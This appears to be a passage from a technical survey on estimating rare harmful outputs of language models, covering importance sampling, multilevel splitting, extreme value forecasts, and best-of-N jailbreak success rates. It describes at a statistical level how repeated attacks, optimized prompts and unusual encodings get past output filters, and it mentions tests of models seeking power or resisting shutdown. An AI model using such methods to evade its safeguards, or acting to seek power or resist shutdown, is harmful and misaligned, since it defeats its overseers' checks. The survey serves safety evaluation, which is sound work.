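Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this problem low probability estimation and built a test for it. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, which always output the token with the highest logit. The inputs were eight kinds of random strings, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Spanish and computer code. They drew each token in a string independently from a fixed probability distribution.

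Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a model would output a particular token next. They chose tokens unrelated to harm because the tokens' probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established this by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. Each estimation method could call the model only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, so naive sampling would produce, on average, less than one example of even the most common of these tokens.

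### Searching for inputs that trigger the event

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of answers, with proposals that favour the target token.

The simpler method measures how much each possible token at each input position raises the target's logit on average. It then makes the tokens that raise the logit more common. Because it treats the positions separately, it can miss targets that depend on combinations of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two input tokens match.

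The other method considers whole inputs and draws each one with a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(target logit / T),

where a smaller T favours promising inputs more strongly. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so the method starts from a random input and proposes changes to one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which ensures that, in the long run, inputs appear in the right proportions. This method did better on the two- and four-layer models and the simpler one on the one-layer model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

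The search gets harder as models grow. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues made the Metropolis–Hastings method 16.4% faster on the one-layer model by screening out poor changes early. On the larger GPT-2, they found that both versions gave estimates that were far from the true probabilities and tended to be too low. They suspect that 65,536 calls are too few for the search to reach the inputs that produce the rare output.

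### Recombining activations

Activation extrapolation does not search for inputs at all. A language model's last step converts a vector of activations into logits, so that vector determines which token wins. Wu and Hilton's main method of this type, quadratic logit decomposition, has four steps:

1. The tester runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the final activation vector for each.
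2. The tester splits every vector into its component along one direction, chosen for its importance to the target token, and a remainder.
3. A program pairs every component with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors.
4. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the target token would win.

The method helps when an event requires two rare values at once. Suppose the target wins only if the component and the remainder each take a value that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, independently of each other. The event then has a probability of one in 100 million, and a sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not include it. But the sample will include each rare value about 6.6 times. Pairing every component with every remainder gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 succeed, or one in 100 million. If the event depends on the component alone, recombining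 adds no information.

The tester chooses the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. The program will pair the two unusual values even if they never occur together in real inputs, and the estimate will then be too high. With far more than 65,536 samples, the method's accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this limit to the independence assumption.

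### Why the winner of the test may not be enough

Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a baseline that gave the same guess for every token. A bell curve fitted to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit was barely better than the baseline.

Wu and Hilton nevertheless wanted methods that need no example of the failure, because importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if its search finds none, and some failures can't feasibly be found by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random.

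Wu and Hilton, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also hope developers can use the estimates to train a model to lower its own estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, which developers already do. A method that needs no examples of failures might also reduce failures that nobody has found. ARC is especially concerned about models that behave well in training and badly afterwards, as its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains.

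ARC has since shown that estimation without sampling can work in a simple case. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the distribution of activations changes from one layer of a network to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. But the networks had random weights and the inputs followed a normal distribution, so the result is not evidence about trained language models.

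### Reaching a rare event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing the failure:

1. The tester draws 1,000 random inputs and scores them.
2. The tester sets the first level at the score that the best 100 inputs reach, and discards the other 900.
3. The tester copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then makes random edits to each copy. An edit stands only if the input stays above the level and passes a check, such as the Metropolis–Hastings rule, that keeps inputs in their natural proportions.
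4. The tester sets the next level from the new scores and repeats the process until the level reaches the point of failure.

The estimated probability is the product of the shares of inputs that got from each level to the next. If there are six such steps and a tenth of the inputs pass each one, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

In the ideal case, with N inputs, K levels and a share r reaching each level, the relative standard error is about √(K(1 − r)/(rN)), which is 23% here. With 20 edits per copy at each level, the procedure scores about 101,000 inputs in total, while naive sampling would need about 18.5 million for the same precision.

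In practice, errors in the shares multiply too. If the edits explore the possible inputs poorly and each of the six shares comes out 20% too low, the final estimate will be about a quarter of the true value. A failure that depends on an exact password is even harder to estimate, because inputs that nearly contain the password may score no higher than any others.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test. Text is awkward to edit gradually, so they made small changes to the final activation vectors. Their score was the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when this score reaches zero. They used 2,000 vectors, kept the top 40% at each level and made 900 attempts to move each vector per level. With 40% kept at each level, an event with a probability of one in a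 billion takes about 23 levels.

Keeping the vectors in their natural proportions requires a formula for how common each one is. Parulekar and Liu approximated these frequencies with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under the approximation, and that probability can differ greatly from the one under real inputs.

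The choice of curve mattered much more for hexadecimal inputs, the hardest of the three kinds tested, than for the other two. With hexadecimal inputs, the chosen curve gave an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one of the 12 target tokens (8%), while an ordinary bell curve did so for 11 (92%).

Repeating the estimate does not reveal this bias. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times for each of 264 tokens, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. A tester who saw five nearly identical estimates could easily conclude that they were accurate. Some of the activation vectors may also not correspond to any possible text. The method takes 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition, so it is worth using only if its estimates are clearly better.

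### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Whether they are better depends on how one measures error. Squared error, the usual measure, is unsuitable for probabilities that differ by factors of thousands. If the true rate is one in a billion and the estimate is 100 times too high, the squared error is about 1 in 100 trillion. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the estimate is only 10% too high, the squared error is 100 times larger.

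Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The rule penalizes large underestimates far more than large overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. For estimates 100 times too low or too high, the losses are 94 and 3.6.

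Unlike squared error in the logarithm, the Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest best estimate gives the lowest expected loss. Suppose a tester thinks a rate is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. The expected rate is about 5 in 10 million, but an answer of 1 in 10 million minimizes the expected squared logarithmic error. For a quantity like R, which is itself an average, using squared logarithmic error would encourage testers to report figures that are too low.

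The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each method's estimate p̂ with ap̂ᶜ + b, fitting the constants to the true probabilities of other tokens. The constant b raises zeros to a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester in practice has no true probabilities to fit the constants to.

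In their study of rare answers to a fixed prompt, Yang and colleagues treated an estimate of zero as an infinite error. They reported the error that 95% of repeated estimates stayed within, so a method could occasionally return zero without its reported error becoming infinite.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

loss = p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

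The small constant ε prevents an infinite result at zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, underestimates cost more, and without ε the formula is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. These are the average losses on the four-layer model, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Itakura–Saito, after adjustment | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
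|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | not included | 28 | 4,547 |

A different method does best in each column. The first column comes from Wu and Hilton and the others from Parulekar and Liu, who also corrected a bug that had made quadratic logit decomposition look worse. The first and last columns use almost the same scoring rule, so importance sampling ranks first in one and last in the other mainly because its estimates of zero are unadjusted in the last column. Even where it ranks first, its average loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were 11 times too high or about four times too low.

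The penalty for a zero estimate is partly arbitrary. In the last column, a zero estimate for a one-in-10-million event has a loss of about 300,000, and doubling ε would halve that. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. The comparison between splitting and quadratic logit decomposition hardly changed, but the importance sampling losses fell steeply as ε grew.

Splitting performs better than quadratic logit decomposition when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, although the difference is negligible on the two-layer model (51 against 54). It performs worse when underestimates are penalized more, because a few of its estimates are far too low, while quadratic logit decomposition usually overestimates. Overestimates are the safer error for a harm that must not happen even once. But quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate because of a faulty independence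 assumption, which may not fail in the same direction in another model.

The reference probabilities are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its measured rate has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events that occurred least often, splitting no longer consistently outperformed the other methods with the same amount of computation. It still outperformed them on all three models for events with probabilities of about 1 to 5 in 100 million.

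### What carries over to an output filter

How well these methods would work for an output filter is a matter of reasoning, not a published result.

A filter's score can provide the levels for splitting. Suppose a filter blocks answers that score 0.5 or more. The developer could estimate what share of the model's harmful answers score below 0.9, what share of those score below 0.7, and what share of those score below 0.5. If each share is a tenth, the miss rate is one in 1,000. Splitting would be useful for a very strong filter or a stack of several. The filter in the running example misses 5% of harmful answers, which is common enough to measure by counting misses in a sample.

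In that example, the harmful answer is the rarer part of the event, since only about one query in a million produces one. The filter's score is a poor guide for finding those queries. Setting levels at increasingly high scores leads to harmful answers that the filter detects and blocks. The failures are harmful answers with low scores, and almost all ordinary traffic also scores low.

A low score therefore does not mean an answer is harmless, or even nearly harmless. In Leong's monitoring experiment, for example, optimized prompts fooled a classifier. Splitting would discard such cases at the first level and leave them out of the estimate. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, which keeps some samples in every group, would stay correct on average but could need very many samples.

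The developer would need a second score, which measures how close an answer is to being harmful, from a judge that does not share the filter's blind spots. Yang and colleagues explain that such a score is hard to obtain because it has to rank answers that are not failures by how near they are to failing. The ideal score would be the probability of failure, but being able to calculate that would already solve the problem. A score can be learned from examples, but ordinary sampling produces only one failure in 20 million queries at the running example's rate.

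Another obstacle to splitting over queries is that the tester has to know how likely an edited query is compared with the original to decide whether to accept the edit. Wu and Hilton could calculate this because they had constructed the inputs from known token probabilities, but no formula gives the probability that a user will send a particular query.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the inputs, which a developer could train on past queries. The estimate would then apply to the queries that model generates instead of the ones users send. The estimate would probably give almost no weight to a new jailbreak that thousands of people are about to copy.

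The closest published work, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by constructing prompts from random numbers. It converts the numbers into strings of tokens and uses splitting to find prompts that produce ever longer or more repetitive answers. The method requires only the text of the answers, and it worked on commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities varied substantially with how the prompts were constructed, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. Length also suits splitting unusually well because an answer can always be slightly longer, whereas a refusal may give no sign of how close the model came to complying.

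Quadratic logit decomposition requires only a sample of real inputs, not a formula. Many guard models give their verdict as a single token, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so a miss is the kind of event Wu and Hilton designed the method for. With 10,000 harmful answers from the deployed model, the developer could form 100 million artificial activation vectors and, in principle, estimate a miss rate well below one in 10,000. The estimate would depend on the independence assumption, and checking that assumption at such low rates would require the much larger sample of harmful answers that the method was meant to avoid.

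## Extrapolating to larger deployments with extreme value theory

Suppose a developer has measured the failure probability of 1,000 queries and found it tiny for all of them. A billion queries will include some that are far riskier, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate how much riskier. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. Applied to queries, the method doesn't need a search for failures or a formula for how likely each query is, but it assumes that the pattern among the measured queries continues among much rarer ones.

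### Two theorems about extremes

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only a Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet distribution. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages.

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the draws above a high threshold. Under the same conditions, the amounts by which they exceed the threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution. The share of them that lie more than y above the threshold is then

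(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The shape parameter determines which of the three families the maximum approaches, and it has a large effect on risk. These are the heights above the threshold, in units of σ, that one exceedance in ten, in 1,000 and in a million would reach:

| Tail | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
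| Bounded (Weibull, ξ = −0.5) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Light (Gumbel, ξ = 0) | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Heavy (Fréchet, ξ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |

With a bounded tail, there is a worst possible value, and a moderately sized test already comes close to it. With a light tail, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the maximum by the same amount. With a heavy tail, each tenfold increase raises the maximum by more than the last, and the worst case in deployment can be far beyond anything in the test.

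Both theorems describe a limit and do not establish how high the threshold must be for the formula to be accurate. A tester with 1,000 queries may not have reached a threshold that high.

### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. Their experiments had no output filter, so the failure probability p of a query is g(x). Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

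1. The tester draws m queries at random and estimates p for each, by sampling many answers or with a cheaper method such as importance sampling.
2. The tester converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
3. The tester ranks the scores. The i-th highest has an estimated rarity of i/(m + 1), so the highest of 1,000 counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 query.
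4. The tester fits a straight line, ln(rarity) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
5. The tester extends the line to a rarity of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and converts the score there back into a probability.

The line comes from the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above ψ is 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)). Far out in the tail, this is almost exactly e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), whose logarithm, −ψ/β + μ/β, is linear in ψ.

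Solving the fitted line at a rarity of 1/n gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Undoing the score then gives

−ln p = C × n^(1/a),

where C is a constant and a is negative. Every tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of a third. Extending the pattern gives these forecasts:

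| Rarity of the query | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.8 | 45% |

The riskiest query in the test fails once in 10,000 attempts, while the riskiest of a million queries is likely to fail about once in 15 attempts.

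The same line gives what Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one query in 2.4 billion would fail at least half the time. To estimate the chance of at least one failure in n queries, they draw n failure probabilities at random, taking common ones from the measured queries and rare ones from the line.

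Averaging p along the whole line gives the overall failure rate, about 1.3 in a million in the example. Queries rarer than one in 1,000 contribute about 90% of that rate, so the plain average of the 1,000 measured probabilities would typically be several times too low.

The scores might not have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues justify assuming one partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a crude kind of optimization, so the highest score might rise in a similar way. The main evidence for the method has to come from tests.

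### How the forecasts compared with measurements

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues repeatedly took 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the evaluation set, forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They also tried a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. This is equivalent to assuming that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution.

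These are the average errors in orders of magnitude:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2,500. Larger evaluation sets improved accuracy, and 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

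The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit did so 72% of the time. The log-normal fit was especially poor at estimating the share of queries above a chosen level, where its error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. Most of the extra queries were ordinary and provided little information about the extremes.

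Jones and colleagues studied the chance of at least one failure in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, but they created the larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. These deployments could not contain any kind of query too rare to appear in that pool.

Most of these results also use proxies for harm. One was the probability that the model writes a particular sentence containing dangerous information. Another was the probability of the key word in that sentence given the words before it, which corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the answer. Each takes a single pass through the model to compute, but neither counts other ways of conveying the same information.

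In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries (the evaluation set) to forecast the highest probability among 1,000 to 10,000 others (the deployment set). The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude when they reused the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast. In cases where no evaluation query produced the key word more than half the time but a deployment query did, they correctly forecast this 75% of the time. The error was smaller than in the larger test partly because the probabilities were higher, and a forecast of 0.3 cannot be more than 0.5 orders of magnitude too low.

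The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown. The queries varied in their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. On individual questions, the method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

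### Forecasting from harmful-answer probabilities

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with their importance sampling estimates of g(x). They then forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above a level τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

where F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below τ. The forecast matched the measured results well.

This was an easy test. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of their rewordings, 25 per request, to evaluation and 70% to deployment, so nearly every request had wordings in both sets. The deployment set was also only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The result shows that the forecast works for new wordings of known requests, but the test did not cover new requests or much larger deployments.

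The formula also cannot extrapolate. Although the paper introduces the formula through extreme value theory, it takes F(τ) directly from the evaluation queries rather than from a fitted tail. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. In a random 30/70 split, the riskiest query is in the deployment set 70% of the time, and the formula then gives a zero chance of seeing a probability as high as that query's. The estimates are still useful because a tester could fit a Gumbel tail to them.

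### How much ten points can determine

The Gumbel-tail method gives a point estimate without an interval. If the tail is exactly straight, standard theory provides an interval. The slope depends on the nine gaps between the ten highest scores, and its 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 2.2 times the estimate. In the worked example, if the one-in-100 score is known exactly, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query is 6.5%, with an interval of 0.4% to 67%. For the one-in-a-billion query, the forecast is 45%, with an interval of 7% to 97%.

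Even a perfectly known line would leave some uncertainty, because the riskiest of a million queries is not always a one-in-a-million query. In 95% of deployments, it would be between a one-in-270,000 query and a one-in-40-million query, so its failure probability in the example would be between 3% and 24%. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) explains that, in general, an interval for an extreme quantile covers only the error in estimating it, not the randomness of future events, and therefore recommends forecasting a whole probability distribution.

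Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated how noisy this method is with 44 evaluation queries and a deployment about 20 times larger. With a perfectly straight tail, the root-mean-square error was as large as the error from misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of 25. Better line fitting could at most roughly halve the squared error, because some of it comes from chance in the deployment itself.

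They also found that forecasts tend to be too high, mainly because the usual estimates of rarity place the top scores too close together and because the method regresses rarity on score instead of score on rarity. For a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment has. For a deployment a million times larger, their formula gives a factor of about 86. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrected positions for the points that completely remove the bias when the tail is straight.

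Fitting the line to the 100 highest scores instead of the top ten reduces the standard error of the slope from about 33% to 10%. But the tail must then be straight over a 100-fold range of rarities instead of a tenfold one. If it bends within that range, the extra points make the line fit the most extreme scores less well.

### Bends in the tail and missing kinds of query

The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly with rarity than a straight line, as they do for a bell curve, and too low if they rise faster. The evaluation set may not show a bend that begins beyond its highest score.

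A kind of query too rare to appear in the evaluation set causes a worse error. Suppose one query in 100,000 in the worked example uses a new jailbreak that succeeds half the time. There is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 evaluation queries uses it, in which case the fitted line will be the same as before. But the one-in-a-million query now has a failure probability of about 50%, not 6.5%, and the average failure rate rises from 1.3 to 6.3 in a million. A more flexible curve would not help, because the measured scores contain no information about the new jailbreak.

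Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts from real users, using WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast from 250 evaluation prompts to 2,050 deployment prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

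The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were mostly too high, and the source of the queries probably explains much of the difference. In their main tests, one model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so the queries were unlikely to include a separate, rare kind. Real users are more varied, and a deployed service's traffic is more like the WildChat prompts, so an operator should not count on the forecast being too high.

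Forecasts get worse when the evaluation queries come from a different source than the deployment queries. In an experiment where prompts tried to extract a secret password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest type and the deployment prompts from the others. This raised the squared error of the forecast to about 4.5 times its previous value.

Their remedy was to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part, and trained the model to reduce the error of forecasts from the evaluation part to the deployment part. They blocked updates that would have improved the forecast by making a prompt riskier. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer.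 A gentler version, which barely changed the model, cut the squared error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

This training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it is useful mainly when a developer needs many later forecasts from small samples. It can also make the score less meaningful, because a model trained to avoid leaking the password in its first word might leak it later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 answers and the trained model in none. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and none of their experiments included an output filter.

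### Checking the shape of the tail

A tester could avoid assuming a Gumbel tail by estimating ξ from the data, but this takes many observations. The standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k values above the threshold. With ten values and a true ξ of 0, the 95% interval is roughly −0.6 to 0.6, which includes all three tails in the first table.

Much smaller differences in the shape ξ also change the forecast substantially. In the worked example, with the one-in-100 score and the scale σ held fixed, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query is 0.8% at ξ = −0.1, 6.5% at ξ = 0 and 38% at ξ = 0.1. Estimating ξ to within 0.1 takes about 380 values above the threshold, which means scoring about 38,000 queries if the threshold is the one-in-100 score.

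Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such an estimate can go wrong. The study measured the toxicity of answers from four open-weight models to a standard set of prompts, and three errors appeared along the way:

- **Too few values.** With 2,000 prompts, and so 100 answers above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had found no problem with the smaller sample.
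- **Scores with a ceiling.** The toxicity classifier gives probabilities, which bunch up just below 1. On this scale, estimates of ξ ran from 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling, the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, and the fit was good for all four models.
- **A lucky threshold.** Zhou compared the models at five thresholds. At one of them, two models that were otherwise similar seemed to have different tails. The difference did not hold up at neighbouring thresholds.

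Zhou's scores measure single answers rather than the failure probabilities of queries, so the light tails support the Gumbel assumption only indirectly. When the study replaced the toxicity score with a measure of how improbable the text was, the generalised Pareto distribution did not fit the scores of any model at the thresholds tested, so a good fit for one score is no reason to expect a good fit for another.

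To check the Gumbel-tail method, a tester can refit the line with different numbers of points and see whether the forecast stays about the same. A tester who has scored 10,000 queries can also forecast the highest score from random subsets of 100 and compare the forecasts with the measured value. If these forecasts fail, the tester should not extrapolate further. If they succeed, the tail is probably straight within the range tested, but neither check can detect a bend beyond the data or a kind of query missing from the whole sample.

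### What an output filter does to the tail

With a filter in place, the relevant probability is s(x), whose tail can be quite different from that of g(x). Nobody has published a test of these forecasts for s(x).

In the simplest case, the filter misses 5% of harmful answers to every query. Multiplying every probability by 0.05 adds 3.0 to every −ln p, which breaks the constant-factor pattern. In the worked example, −ln p for the two measured queries becomes 16.8 and 12.2. A line through these points gives 0.9% for the one-in-a-million query, about three times the true value of 0.3%. At one in a billion, the forecast is 17% and the true value is 2.2%. No query can have a failure probability above 5% in this case, but the line continues towards 100%. The error at least overstates the risk, and the tester can avoid it by forecasting g(x) first and then multiplying by 0.05.

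In practice, m(x) varies from query to query. If a filter is best at blocking the answers to blatant requests, it may remove the queries with the highest g(x) from the tail. The ten highest values of s(x) then come from other queries, and a line fitted to g(x) predicts them poorly. A filter may also block nearly all harmful answers except those in some unusual encoding. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from the rare queries that ask for that encoding, and an evaluation set without them will give a forecast that is far too low. The tester therefore has to measure s(x) itself for every evaluation query, and even then needs the sample to include queries whose harmful answers the filter misses.

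A filter also makes measurement harder. The method needs ten queries with a nonzero estimate of s(x), because an estimate of zero has a score of minus infinity. Jones and colleagues had this problem even without a filter. For some substances, fewer than ten queries produced a counted answer in 100 attempts, so they sampled 500. A filter that misses 5% of harmful answers would multiply the required number of attempts by about 20, unless the tester uses importance sampling and includes the filter in the event.

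### From 90,000 queries to a billion

The largest separate deployment set that Jones and colleagues forecast had 90,000 queries, 900 times as many as their smallest evaluation set and 90 times as many as their largest. A service that handles a billion queries a day receives about 11,000 times as many queries daily as that deployment set contained. Forecasting the riskiest query in a day from 1,000 measured ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

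Jones and colleagues expect that the method could extend to a billion queries, since this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and however large the evaluation set is, the highest score is only about ten times rarer than the tenth. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion extends that line by six factors of ten, twice as many as in their longest test. In some settings, their errors grew with the distance extrapolated, and each extra factor of ten makes it more likely that the tail bends or that a new kind of query appears.

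A developer would have to score about 1.1 million queries to forecast the riskiest query in one day's traffic without extrapolating beyond the tested factor of 900, and about 400 million to do the same for a year's traffic. Only the ten riskiest queries enter the fit, so Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by drawing only a few samples from queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

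The average failure rate needs less extrapolation than the worst query. In the worked example, queries rarer than one in a million contribute only about 8% of the average, and most of the rest comes from queries between one in 1,000 and one in a million. That range spans a factor of 1,000, which is about as far as the tests went. The method is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to estimate R than to one who must rule out even a single catastrophic failure, provided that no missing kind of query dominates the average.

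Jones and colleagues also propose using the method after release. The operator would track the highest failure probability seen so far and forecast how much longer the service can run before the risk becomes unacceptable. These forecasts would start from real traffic and extrapolate less far than forecasts made before release. The operator would still have to score the logged queries and revise the forecast whenever users or attackers began sending new kinds of queries.

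## Predicting success over many repeated attempts

Extreme value forecasts count each query once, but someone whose request fails can try again. Suppose this attacker learns nothing from failure, so every try has the same chance s of producing a harmful answer that gets past the filter. The chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.

If s is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 tries and 99.3% after 1,000. The chance that every try fails falls exponentially, to about 61% of its previous value with each further 100 tries.

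### Why the average falls more slowly

Requests differ in difficulty, so testers report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N tries succeeds. If s is the chance that a single try succeeds on a given request, then after N tries the attacker has probably succeeded on requests with s well above 1/N and failed on those with s well below it. The share of requests still unbroken is roughly the share with s below 1/N. If the share with s below 1/N shrinks as a power of 1/N, so does the attacker's average failure rate.

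To explain a pattern found in earlier experiments, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as N⁻ᵇ if and only if the density of s near zero behaves like sᵇ⁻¹. On 159 requests from HarmBench, they confirmed that the failure rate for each request falls exponentially, even where the average follows a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law because attackers succeeded on every request within the allowed number of tries. Without a tail of very hard requests, its average failure rate fell faster than any power of N.

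Figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, also show how much difficulty varies. In one setting without safeguards, attacks that planted instructions for the model succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If every attempt had that chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The measured success rate within 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

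### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that s varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

s^(α − 1) × (1 − s)^(β − 1).

Averaging (1 − s)ᴺ over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

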